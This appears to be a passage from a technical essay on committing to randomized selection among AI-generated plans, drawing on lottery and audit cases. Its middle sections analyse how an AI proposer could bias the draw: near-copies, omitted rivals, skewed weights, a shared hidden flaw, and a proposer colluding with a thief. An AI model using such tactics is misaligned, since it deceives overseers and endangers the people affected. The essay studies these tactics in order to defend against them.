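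Some of the first winners sued to keep their places. They argued that the result was still random because nobody had known which dates would be favoured, Courthouse News reported. The argument has some force, since applicants who knew nothing about the error could not exploit it. But anyone who had known about it could have entered on the first day, and later applicants had almost no chance. The judge rejected the argument and pointed out that millions of other applicants had followed the rules too. The D.C. Circuit (2012) agreed in July that the winners had no legal right to the results of an unlawful lottery.

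This redraw differs from resubmission because the department gave a specific technical cause, which outsiders could recognise from the dates without considering who had won. The department also kept the same entries, announced a single new draw and did not choose which winners to keep. If every entry had the same chance in the second draw, only about 120 of the 22,316 disappointed winners would have won again.

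But outsiders could not verify that the second draw took place only once. Kroll and colleagues report that the lottery's software appeared to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could reproduce a result. Officials could have run the program repeatedly in private and published the list they preferred, though there is no evidence that they did. The department could have prevented this by naming a public seed when it cancelled the first results.

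### Limiting the number of attempts

The simplest remedy is to give each decision one slot. An independent register names each decision before the operator submits any plans, and accepts one commitment record under that name. If the draw fails, the default applies. The register has to describe each decision by what is at stake, such as the budget, site and period. Otherwise an operator could split or rename the decision to get another slot.

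Where a single slot would be too strict, a public count of attempts at least helps readers judge how far to trust a result. NoCherry's receipts include the number of commitments a server holds for the same series. If an operator's favourite among eight plans wins on the ninth attempt, a reader can calculate that nine fair draws would select that plan at least once 70% of the time. The count must include abandoned and failed attempts, and it is reliable only if the operator cannot obtain a second identity.

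A limit on total risk can allow several draws while preserving a guarantee against hidden harm. Each draw from a quantilizer has a cost multiple of 1/q, and these multiples add up even if the operator carries out only one of the drawn plans. The record can therefore cap the sum, with each draw adding 1/q to it.

With a budget of 20, the operator could draw twice from the top 10%, since each draw uses 10. It could also draw once from the top 10%, once from the top 20% and once from the top 40%, which uses 10 + 5 + 2.5 = 17.5. Every attempt uses at least 1, even a draw from the entire base distribution, so the budget eventually runs out. The operator can apply the budget without knowing how likely harmful plans are. If their base probability is 0.0001, a budget of 20 keeps the chance of drawing one to at most 0.2%.

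The budget does not prevent an operator from using extra draws to get a harmless plan it prefers, so the budget needs a separate limit on the number of attempts alongside it.

**Honest replanning.** Sometimes the world changes and all the plans need revising. Suppose the eight plans describe delivery routes, and a flood closes a bridge that several of them use. A new set is reasonable, but the operator should not be able to use the flood as an excuse to get rid of an unwelcome plan. As with a plan reported infeasible, the record should name the valid grounds, such as the closure of a particular bridge for more than two days. An independent body should confirm the event and that neither the operator nor the AI system caused it. Replanning needs two further rules:

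1. The event leads to a new set whichever plan won the draw.
2. The new draw uses a later beacon round, appears in the public count and uses up part of the same risk budget.

The first rule sometimes forces the operator to abandon a good plan that never used the bridge. Without this rule, however, the operator could keep its favourite after a flood and replace any other plan.

A fixed schedule avoids most of these judgements, because nobody has to decide whether a change is large enough to justify another draw. For example, the operator might submit a new set of plans every Monday for the following week, regardless of how the previous plan turned out. The risk still adds up over repeated draws. With a base probability of 0.0001 for harmful plans, 50 weekly draws from the top 10% give the same 5% bound as before. Drawing from the top half each time would lower the bound to 1%. An operator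 who dislikes Monday's plan could also work slowly and wait for the next draw, so the record should specify how much of each plan the operator has to complete before then.

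## What the right order cannot guarantee

An operator can freeze the list on time, use a reliable randomness beacon, complete the draw and carry out the winning plan, and still do something harmful or self-serving. The draw can only select a plan on the list, which the proposer writes. Before the freeze deadline, the proposer may decide which plans to submit, how many, and sometimes how much weight each gets.

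### Shaping the list before the deadline

The easiest way to bias the draw is to submit near-copies of one plan. Suppose there are eight plans to modernise a factory, and five of them buy the same machines from the same supplier, with small differences such as the delivery date. A uniform draw gives that supplier a 62.5% chance. If the length of the list has no limit, the proposer can raise that chance by adding more copies. Against seven rival plans, m copies win with probability m/(m + 7), so 63 copies give a 90% chance. A language model can write 63 variants quickly, and if the original passes the verifier, most of the variants probably will too.

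The proposer can also leave out good alternatives. Dropping four of seven rivals raises a favourite's chance from one in eight to one in four. Readers can spot copies on a published list but not omissions, because a list of four sensible plans looks the same whether the proposer knew of four or eight. Requiring at least eight entries changes little if the proposer can fill the empty places with near-copies.

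Weights can also bias the draw. If the favourite has a weight of 4 and each of the seven others a weight of 1, the favourite wins about 36% of the time. Recording the weights before the draw stops anyone from changing them later, but whoever sets them can still choose them to favour a particular plan. Even if the weights come from a neutral formula, such as one based on expected savings, the proposer can write optimistic estimates for the plan it prefers.

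A flaw shared by all the plans does more damage than any of these, and it can arise without bad intent. Suppose the factory's specification limits emissions and injuries but has no rule about the manual shut-off switch, and one AI system writes all eight plans assuming the switch is unnecessary. Every plan passes, and every possible seed selects a plan that removes the switch. Rejecting the drawn plan and taking the next one does not help, because the next one has the same flaw.

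### Multiple entries in the US visa lottery

The US lottery for H-1B visas shows how much near-copies can affect a real draw. These visas let US employers temporarily hire foreign workers in specialised occupations. Congress limits them to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with an advanced degree from a US institution. Since 2020, employers have first registered the people they want to hire. When there are too many registrations, U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) selects some at random.

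Until 2024, each registration was a separate entry, and any number of employers could register the same person. In fiscal year 2021, 700 people had at least five registrations, according to the National Law Review. Two years later, 9,155 people did, and one person had more than 80. If USCIS selects 16% of registrations, someone with one registration has a 16% chance of being selected, someone with five has a 58% chance, and someone with 80 is almost certain to be selected.

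The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), to which USCIS belongs, changed the system for fiscal year 2025. DHS's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024) explains that each person now enters the draw once, however many employers register them. If USCIS selects the person, all of those employers may apply for the visa. USCIS (2024) published the figures for the last year of the old system and the first year of the new one:

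| | Fiscal year 2024: one entry per registration | Fiscal year 2025: one entry per person |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible registrations | 758,994 | 470,342 |
| People registered | About 446,000 | About 442,000 |
| Employers | About 52,000 | About 52,700 |
| Registrations per person | 1.70 | 1.06 |

The numbers of people and employers hardly changed, but registrations fell by 38%. Registrations beyond the first for each person fell by roughly 90%, from about 313,000 to about 28,000. DHS had removed the advantage these extra registrations gave in the draw but had not banned them.

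This comparison of two years is not an experiment. USCIS was also investigating fraud and referring cases for prosecution, and it credits both that work and the new rule for the fall. Some of the extra registrations in 2024 came from people with several real job offers. The registration fee does not explain the fall, because it was still $10 for fiscal year 2025, according to EB-5 Insights' *USCIS Announces H-1B Cap Initial Registration Final Rule for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024). The size and timing of the fall make the new rule the most likely main cause.

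An AI proposer would probably respond to the old incentive even more strongly than employers did. Employers had to pay for each registration, and several of them had to register the same person. A single AI system can write extra plans at almost no cost.

For fiscal year 2027, DHS weighted the draw so that each person is entered between one and four times, depending on the job's pay category, which compares its salary with the usual pay for that occupation in that area. *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (DHS, 2025) responds to members of the public who expected employers to manipulate these categories. An employer might classify a manager as an industrial engineer if that puts the same salary in a higher category, or locate the job in a cheaper town and later move the worker to an expensive city.

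DHS answers that it will compare the registration with the later visa application and can refuse applications that misstate the job. But it accepts that an employer may really move a job to a cheaper area and gain entries by doing so. Checking for false statements cannot prevent this, because the employer has described the job truthfully.

In the first weighted H-1B draw, only 17.7% of selected registrations were in the lowest wage category, according to SHRM's *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap*. The figure does not show how many employers raised salaries and how many relabeled jobs to reach a higher category. Total registrations also fell, from 343,981 to 211,600, but the registration fee had risen from $10 to $215, which discouraged employers from registering people they might not hire, according to Adams and Reese's *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data*.

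### A sample cannot show what is missing

Auditors treat the fairness of a sample and the completeness of the list behind it as separate questions. Karamuk and colleagues make the same distinction for their sampling protocol, NoCherry. They state that a random sample of the committed items gives evidence about their quality, but not about whether the data holder left something out.

Accountants have long worked with this limit. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the board that oversees audits of US public companies, explains that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. Even examining every recorded item would not help. The auditor has to start from a source in which the omitted items would appear. For instance, an auditor can look for unrecorded debts by examining the company's later payments, and for unrecorded sales by checking whether each shipment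 in the shipping documents appears in the accounts.

Election audits need similar preparation. *Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020) calls for a meaningful paper trail first and an audit second. *Risk-Limiting Audits* (IFES, 2024), an international guide, lists a trustworthy audit trail and a ballot manifest among the prerequisites. A separate compliance audit checks whether the paper trail is good enough to rely on.

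Suppose a box of 1,000 ballots disappears before anyone scans them or writes the manifest. The number of vote records will still match the number of cards in the manifest, as Colorado requires, because the box is missing from both. A random sample will not reveal the loss either. But officials can compare the number of ballots with the sign-in sheets, which whoever lost the box did not write. If 1,000 more people signed in than there are ballots, officials know that something is wrong.

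A plan draw could have its own compliance audit before the freeze deadline. The verifier would log every plan it receives, and an auditor would check that the list includes every plan that passed. The auditor could also sample the proposer's drafts. If the proposer wrongly withheld a tenth of several thousand good drafts, a random sample of 50 of those drafts would have only about a 0.5% chance of missing every withheld one.

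These logs can reveal a plan that the proposer wrote and then withheld, but not one that it never wrote, because an AI system can avoid a line of thought without leaving any record. Finding those missing ideas requires someone other than the proposer to look for plans.

### Merging near-copies

Each group of equivalent plans could get a single entry, an approach based on the H-1B reform. In the factory example, the five near-copies become one group among four, and their combined chance of selection falls from 62.5% to 25%. A second random draw should then pick a plan within the winning group. Otherwise the operator could choose the version it prefers.

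USCIS can merge a person's entries because each person may be registered under only one passport or travel document. DHS refused to accept a wider range of documents because it feared that someone might enter once with a passport and again with a work permit number.

The wording of two plans does not settle whether they count as the same plan. Two plans may share almost every sentence and differ only in the supplier they name, while two others may have no sentence in common and lead to the same result. Whether a difference matters also depends on whom it affects. A change of supplier may be trivial to the factory's workers but worth millions to the proposer.

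A numerical measure of similarity does not solve the problem, because a proposer that knows the threshold can write copies that differ just enough to count as separate plans. It can also get its favourite's rivals merged. Suppose the rule groups plans whenever a chain of similar plans connects them, and the favourite competes with seven distinct rivals. The proposer adds six plans, each a compromise between two of the rivals, which link all seven into a single group. The favourite's chance of being drawn rises from 12.5% to 50%.

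Plans are probably better grouped by a few important consequences, such as the supplier, the site and any irreversible steps. The operator should fix these categories before anyone writes a plan, and an independent person should assign plans to them, since proposers would otherwise choose convenient labels, as employers might with job codes. Proposers could also manipulate the weights. When several employers register the same person, USCIS uses the lowest of the weights so that nobody gains by adding a better-paid duplicate. In a plan draw with competing proposers, this rule would let a rival reduce a plan's chance by submitting a low-weight copy.

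Merging also discards some information. One critic of the H-1B reform argued that outstanding candidates attract several job offers and deserve the extra chances. DHS replied that the number of registrations is not always a good measure of talent. If proposers that worked separately agree on a plan, that may be a sign that the plan is good, but copies from a single system are not evidence of the plan's quality.

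Even perfect merging leaves the proposer free to omit good plans and to repeat one hidden flaw across plans that otherwise differ.

### Several proposers

Dividing the list among several proposers limits each to its own share of the places. If four proposers have two places each, one that fills both with copies of its favourite plan gives that plan only a 25% chance of being drawn. The others can also submit the plans it left out.

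Two proposers that collude get 50%, and so does one that enters under two names. The operator therefore has to know who is behind each proposer. It must also choose the proposers in a way none of them controls, because a proposer that invites its own competitors can invite friendly ones.

Separate companies may still produce plans with the same flaw, especially if they use the same language model or models trained on similar data. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that if two redundant safety components each fail at most once in n cases, both fail together at most once in n² cases, but only if their failures are independent. Suppose two teams each write a safety specification that misses 10% of dangerous flaws. Only 1% of flaws get past both specifications if their gaps are unrelated, but 10% still do if the teams overlook the same things.

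Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications because an adequate one is so hard to write. A second team of specification writers may help more against shared flaws than a second proposer would.

### Fixing the source of the plans, and drawing twice

The operator can go further and stop the proposer from writing individual plans. The record then specifies a generator, consisting of a specific model version, its instructions and its settings. The plans are sampled randomly from this generator, which serves as the base distribution. If people have good reason to trust the generator, the quantilizer's limit on hidden harm applies again. But someone who runs the generator privately can produce 1,000 samples and submit the eight they like best.

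Two seeds can close this gap, an earlier one for writing the plans and a later one for choosing among them. The following design is a proposal that combines methods from other fields, not an established procedure:

1. The operator registers a record that specifies the generator, the number of samples, the specification, the verifier, the rule for merging plans and two future beacon rounds.
2. The first beacon value supplies the generator's random numbers, and the generator writes, say, 160 plans.
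3. The verifier checks all 160. Every plan that passes goes on the list, which the operator registers and publishes.
4. After a period for objections, the second beacon value selects the plan.

Anyone with access to the generator can use the first seed to repeat the second step and see whether a plan is missing, much as an accountant can use shipping documents to find items omitted from the books.

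One seed would be enough if the generator always wrote exactly the same plans from the same random numbers. But a large model may produce slightly different text on different computers, and a time limit can change which proofs finish. With a single seed, the operator could rerun the process until its favourite was in the winning position. With two seeds, the operator can still choose between runs, but without knowing which position will win. If one run gives its favourite supplier one plan in eight and another gives it two in eight, submitting the second list raises the supplier's chance from 12.5% to 25%. The wait for the second seed also lets people correct mistakes while nobody knows whom a correction would help.

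The design leaves the choice of generator open to abuse. A model that usually recommends one supplier gives that supplier an advantage whatever the seeds are. An operator could try hundreds of instructions in private, using practice seeds, and register the wording that most often produces the plan it prefers. Somebody other than the proposer should therefore write the instructions, although this would not remove a preference that the model acquired in training.

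### When the proposer writes the whole list

Some operators will have only one proposer and no trusted generator. For them, there is a good argument that the draw adds little safety. A proposer that can exploit a gap in the specification can do so in all eight plans, and then any plan the draw selects will be harmful.

The argument is correct when every plan on the list does the same harm. But the draw prevents the proposer from choosing which plan the system carries out, and sometimes the harm depends on that choice. Suppose eight maintenance plans each switch off a building's alarm on a different night, and a thief can come on only one of those nights. A proposer working with the thief would pick that night if it could, but a draw gives it one chance in eight.

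To be sure of success, the proposer would have to make every plan harmful, which gives reviewers more opportunities to notice. Suppose they examine all eight plans before the deadline and cancel the process if they find a harmful one. They recognise each harmful plan with probability d, independently of the others. If m of the eight plans are harmful, the proposer succeeds with probability

(m/8) × (1 − d)^m.

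Without a draw, it would submit one harmful plan, choose it, and succeed with probability 1 − d. The table compares this with the best it can do against a draw:

| Chance of recognising each harmful plan | Success if the proposer chooses | Best chance of success with a draw | Harmful plans it would submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 66% | 8 |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 4 or 5 |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 1 or 2 |

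The draw makes a large difference with even moderately good reviewers, but it makes no difference if the harmful plans are so alike that reviewers recognise either all of them or none. The proposer can then put the same flaw in all eight plans and, if reviewers have a 20% chance of finding it, succeed 80% of the time with or without a draw. Requiring plans that differ in substance therefore prevents duplicates and also makes deception harder, provided that the plans differ in the parts where harm could be hidden.

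## A complete run for an AI planner, with its delays and costs

Suppose a grid company decides every week which power lines to switch off for maintenance. An AI planner writes possible schedules, a verifier checks that each one leaves enough lines in service, and 200 schedules pass. The company and its timetable are fictional, but the processing times below come from published tests.

The company operates the draw. The energy regulator, a university and a neighbouring grid company each run a registration server. Work on the list starts on Monday for maintenance the following week.

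### From the first draft to the archive

| Step | When | Who does it | What they could gain by cheating | What stops them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Monday | The AI planner | Fill the list with versions of one schedule | A public seed for the generator, and one entry per group of similar schedules |
| Checking | Tuesday | The company, using the verifier | Pass a favourite or reject its rivals | Others can recheck the certificates and the log of rejected schedules |
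| Freezing | Wednesday, 11 a.m. | The company | Leave a rule open and settle it after the draw | A complete commitment record |
| Registration | Wednesday, by noon | The three servers | Backdate a record as a favour to the company | Checkers demand a receipt from all three |
| Draw | Wednesday, 1 p.m. | The beacon's operators | Tell the company the value in advance | Many of them would have to collude |
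| Recomputation | Wednesday, from 1 p.m. | Any checker | Wrongly dispute an unwelcome result | Anyone else can repeat the calculation |
| Execution | The following week | The company's crews | Report an unwelcome schedule as impossible | An independent body decides |
| Archiving | After every step | The company and the regulator | Lose the evidence of an abandoned draw | The servers and the regulator keep their own copies |

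A longer list does not stop an operator who already knows the seed. The operator would need to try 200 versions of the record on average, which takes about a tenth of a second at the speed Karamuk and colleagues measured on a laptop.

To recompute the draw, a checker hashes the record, compares the result with the three receipts, and verifies the signature on the beacon value. The checker then derives the seed, applies the selection rule, and examines the winning schedule's certificate. The checker can also rerun the verifier on some of the other schedules. If ten of the 200 had passed wrongly, rechecking 20 at random would have a 66% chance of finding at least one.

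The archive must contain everything a later checker needs: the record, the schedules with their salts and certificates, the receipts, the beacon value with its signature, and the result of every later check. NIST lets anyone look up old values of its beacon by time or number, but the company should save its own copy in case the service closes. The salts for sealed schedules need particular care, because nobody can check a schedule against its salted hash once the salt is lost.

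### Where the time and money go

The cryptography takes very little time, even for a list 500 times as long:

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Hashing 10 GiB of files | 25 seconds |
| Preparing a commitment to 100,000 items | 0.2 seconds |
| Signing it | 0.085 seconds |
| Verifying a receipt, including the selection | 0.12 or 0.24 seconds, depending on the selection method |
| Waiting for the next drand quicknet value | Up to 3 seconds |
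| Waiting for the next NIST value | Up to 60 seconds |

Karamuk and colleagues measured the processing times on a laptop. They also followed 240 quicknet rounds at two public relays, where the values typically became available 0.2 to 0.7 seconds after the scheduled time, and never early. The NIST beacon is slower but would also suit a weekly draw. Each of its values contains 512 bits and the hash of the previous value, so even NIST cannot change an old one without detection. NIST still labels this version of the beacon a beta.

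Writing and checking the plans takes much longer. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for household robots that gives a language model the reasons its plan is unsafe, so that the model can repair it. The full system averaged 25.5 seconds per task. Part of that is probably the time the model takes to write the plan, because simple planners without the verification loop took 10 to 17 seconds on the same measure. In the main test, the system carried out no hazardous actions and achieved 77.3% of its goals, though it worked from scene descriptions that people had checked by hand.

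In tests by Xu and colleagues, SafeInferCom, the robot planner from the opening section, took an average of 116 to 130 seconds to write and check a plan with their largest model. The slowest 5% of runs took about five minutes or more. At two minutes each, 200 plans would take almost seven hours on one machine.

A grid verifier would have to simulate the flow of power hour by hour and would probably be slower still. If it took ten minutes per schedule and a fifth of the drafts failed, the company would have to check 250 drafts to get 200 that pass, which would take almost 42 hours on one machine or about two hours on 20.

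Suppose the costs of the 200 schedules are spread evenly between $1 million and $1.2 million a week. A random choice then costs on average $100,000 a week more than the cheapest schedule, which is probably far more than the computing costs. Drawing from only the cheapest 20 would reduce the extra cost to about $10,000 a week. But each of those schedules would be ten times as likely to be chosen, so the cap on the expected cost of hidden harm would also be ten times as high.

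### Decisions that are too fast for a draw

Even a quick draw takes several seconds. In the NoCherry tests with clock-based anchors, Karamuk and colleagues waited 6 seconds or more for about one receipt in ten. A protective relay must disconnect a faulty power line within a fraction of a second, so it cannot wait for a beacon. The verifier may also be too slow, since Wu and colleagues designed theirs for planning in advance rather than for fast reactions.

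Human review often takes longer than waiting for the beacon. If reviewers need a day to look for a harmful schedule, a decision due within the hour leaves time for a random draw but not for the review. The scheme therefore suits decisions that are rare, important and known well in advance, such as maintenance, large purchases or the order in which to test new medicines.

For faster decisions, the company can randomly draw a control program instead of an individual action. Once a week, it could draw one of several programs that have passed the check, and that program would then react at full speed. This limits the proposer's influence over which program runs, but it doesn't make the program's individual actions random, so anyone who wants to exploit the program has the rest of the week to study it.

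### When the safety proof goes out of date

The verifier checks each schedule against the state of the grid on Tuesday, but the maintenance starts six days later. Suppose the winning schedule switches off line A for a day, and a storm brings down line B over the weekend. Switching off line A could now black out a town, even though the certificate is still a correct proof about a grid in which line B works.

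The risk keeps growing after the work starts. If there is a 2% chance each day of a change that makes the schedule unsafe, the chance of at least one such change after Wednesday's draw is about 10% by Monday morning and about 22% by the end of the maintenance week. The company should therefore run the verifier again on Monday, and once more before it switches off each line.

These later checks should use new measurements but the same rules. The company updates the list of working lines, the demand forecast, the weather and the number of available staff. The safety specification, the verifier's version and settings, and the random order of the schedules stay the same. The record also has to name the source of each measurement and the time at which the company will read it. If each of three weather forecasts has an independent 10% chance of making a schedule fail, a company that may choose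 among them after the draw can reject a schedule it dislikes 27% of the time.

A later check tests only whether the drawn schedule is still safe. The company may not compare it with the other 199, even if the storm has made one of them much cheaper. If the drawn schedule fails, the company removes it and tests the next one in the random order against the same new measurements. If the storm rules out 30% of the schedules, this takes 1.4 checks on average, or about 14 minutes at ten minutes each. The company makes a new list only after an event that the record lists as grounds for replanning.

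Missing data can be as dangerous as old data. If the sensor on line B stops reporting, a verifier that treats every unreported fault as absent will pass the schedule. Wu and colleagues chose a logic that treats missing facts as unknown, and their system then asks a person for clarification. When they gave it contradictory or uncertain facts, such as an object made of both plastic and metal, it always asked a question instead of approving the plan.

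Collecting new facts may take longer than checking the plan. Wu and colleagues' preferred method took 168 seconds on average to describe a household scene from images, with 76% accuracy. A method that took half as long was only 36% accurate. A grid company already has sensors on its lines and would not start from photographs, but it should measure how long an update takes before setting the timetable.

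Xu and colleagues' system checks every version of a plan separately, but they suggest reusing the results for steps that two versions share. This would save the grid company work if only the last days of a schedule had changed.

The planner can also prepare for likely changes. A schedule might move Tuesday's work to Thursday if line B is out of service. The verifier checks both versions before the freeze deadline, and whether the line is working determines which one is used. Nobody then has to make a new choice during the week, as long as the company cannot take line B out of service to trigger the alternative.

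### Schedules that have to stay secret

A maintenance schedule shows when and where the grid is weakest, so the company may not want to publish any of the 200 candidate schedules. It can register their salted hashes instead, which take about 13 kilobytes. But outsiders then need another way to know that the hidden schedules are real and safe.

The simplest solution is an inspector whom both the company and the public trust. The inspector reads all 200 schedules in confidence, runs the verifier and signs a statement before the draw. The company can publish the winning schedule after the maintenance week.

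A zero-knowledge proof can replace the inspector's signature. For each published hash, the grid company proves that it knows a schedule and a salt that produce this hash, and a certificate that the verifier accepts for that schedule. The proof discloses nothing else about the schedule. It can also cover the whole list. In NIST's *Applications*, the example of choosing officials for an audit includes a proof that no name appears twice in the hidden table. The company could similarly prove that no two entries belong to the same group of near-copies.

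The drawback is that producing a zero-knowledge proof takes far more computing than running the check, because the proof turns every step of the check into arithmetic. Karamuk and colleagues say such proofs about AI evaluation and training take far more computing than their own method, but they give no figure.

Measurements of two related methods give a rough sense of scale. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, tested ways to run a language model on secret questions:

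| Method | Time per question | Whom the owners of the questions and the model have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A computer run by a third party | 0.0530 seconds | The third party |
| Trusted hardware, which keeps data secret even from the computer's owner | 0.0535 seconds | The maker of the hardware |
| Multi-party computation, in which two parties compute jointly on encrypted data | 12.3 seconds | Nobody, if both follow the protocol |

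Trusted hardware added about 1% to the running time, while multi-party computation took about 230 times as long and sent almost 39 gigabytes between the two computers for each question. These measurements were for a language model rather than a plan verifier, and neither method is a zero-knowledge proof, so the overhead for a grid could be very different.

If a zero-knowledge proof also took 230 times as long as the check itself, proving a ten-minute check would take 38 hours per schedule, or 320 days of computing for all 200. The company can avoid much of this computing by proving only that a finished certificate is correct, because checking a certificate is usually much quicker than finding one. If checking took one second per schedule, the proofs for the whole list would take about 13 hours and fit into the timetable.

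For a weekly grid schedule, an inspector is probably the better choice because they can notice a danger that the specification leaves out. A zero-knowledge proof shows only that each schedule passed the recorded check. A proof is more useful if no inspector is acceptable to everyone, for example when rival companies or governments take part in the same draw.

### Where AI researchers already commit before a random choice

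AI researchers already use several parts of this procedure to test models and verify how companies trained them. They use random draws to choose what to inspect, but none of the projects below uses a draw to decide which plan an AI system should carry out.

**Secret benchmark questions.** If a company trains its model on the questions of a public test, the score is no longer a good measure of the model's ability. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but then outsiders cannot judge their quality. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a platform with a prototype online. Contributors commit to their questions and scoring programs and pay a deposit that they lose for misconduct. A public source of randomness determines which questions reviewers see. NoCherry implements the audit part of this proposal, and two of its three authors also worked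 on PeerBench.

In Rajore and colleagues' version, the owner commits to every question separately and the auditor picks which ones to open. If 100 randomly chosen questions are all good, the auditor can conclude that at least 95% of the whole set is good, because a worse set would pass with a probability of at most about 0.6%. But Karamuk and colleagues point out that the auditor chooses the questions privately, so nobody else can tell whether the choice was random. An auditor who wanted to help the owner could pick only good questions.

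Rajore and colleagues also describe a trick in which the owner shows the auditor a good set of questions and then tests models with a bad one. The owner must therefore prove that the test used the same committed set. A grid company could likewise win approval for one schedule and carry out another, so the regulator should compare the lines that crews switch off with the schedule that won.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) uses a public value, such as a lottery result, to determine the test questions. The model's owner and the auditor agree on a program that generates questions, and the public value supplies its random numbers. The public value resembles the first seed in the two-seed design for generating plans, because it prevents either party from choosing convenient questions.

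Their method also saves the auditor work. To measure a score to within a margin g, the owner evaluates on the order of 1/g² answers, and the auditor rechecks only on the order of 1/g. For a margin of one percentage point, the owner evaluates roughly 10,000 answers and the auditor rechecks roughly 100, up to constant factors. A regulator could use the same division of labour to check a company's claims about thousands of plans. Karamuk and colleagues note that Couteau's team reports no implementation.

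A language model that grades answers may give a different score if it is told which model wrote them. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, propose that the grading model first publish a salted hash of its score. It is told which model wrote the answer only after that, and then reveals the score. They demonstrated this on a local test blockchain. The procedure has no random draw, but as with fixing plans before a draw, the score must be final before the grader receives information that could change it.

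The evidence that graders need this protection is weak. For example, Pardasani and Singh found that one model scored another model 1.56 points higher on nine political questions when the author was identified. But they compared 18 pairs of models in several categories, with at most 29 questions per comparison, so a few such differences would appear by chance.

Governments may one day want to verify how a company trained a powerful model without repeating the whole training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early design. Chips would occasionally save a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the company would have to supply a training record that explains the saved hashes. Inspectors could then rerun a few short segments to test the record. The chips have to save the hashes at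 random times, because a company that knew the schedule could load false weights just before each save.

Shavit left open how to prevent anyone from forging such a record, and this is still difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of rerunning parts of a training run as medium and expects it to take one to five years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also proposes rerunning training between randomly chosen neighbouring checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. It describes a possible trick in which the training code only copies in weights prepared in advance. Rerunning that code would reproduce the checkpoints perfectly, so inspectors also have to read the code.

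*SciCheck* (2026) describes the closest procedure to a plan draw. A scientist divides a training run into segments and saves a checkpoint at the start of each. After every pass through the training data, the scientist combines the checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publishes the root on a ledger. Another scientist then reruns segments selected by a random value that appears only later, such as the hash of the next block. If a tenth of the segments are false, a random sample of 20 will include at least one false segment about 88% of the time.

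The scientist keeps the selected segments and deletes the others, so the disk never holds more than one pass of checkpoints plus the segments drawn so far. The grid company should keep the schedules that weren't selected, because it will need the next one on the list if Saturday's storm makes the winning schedule unsafe.
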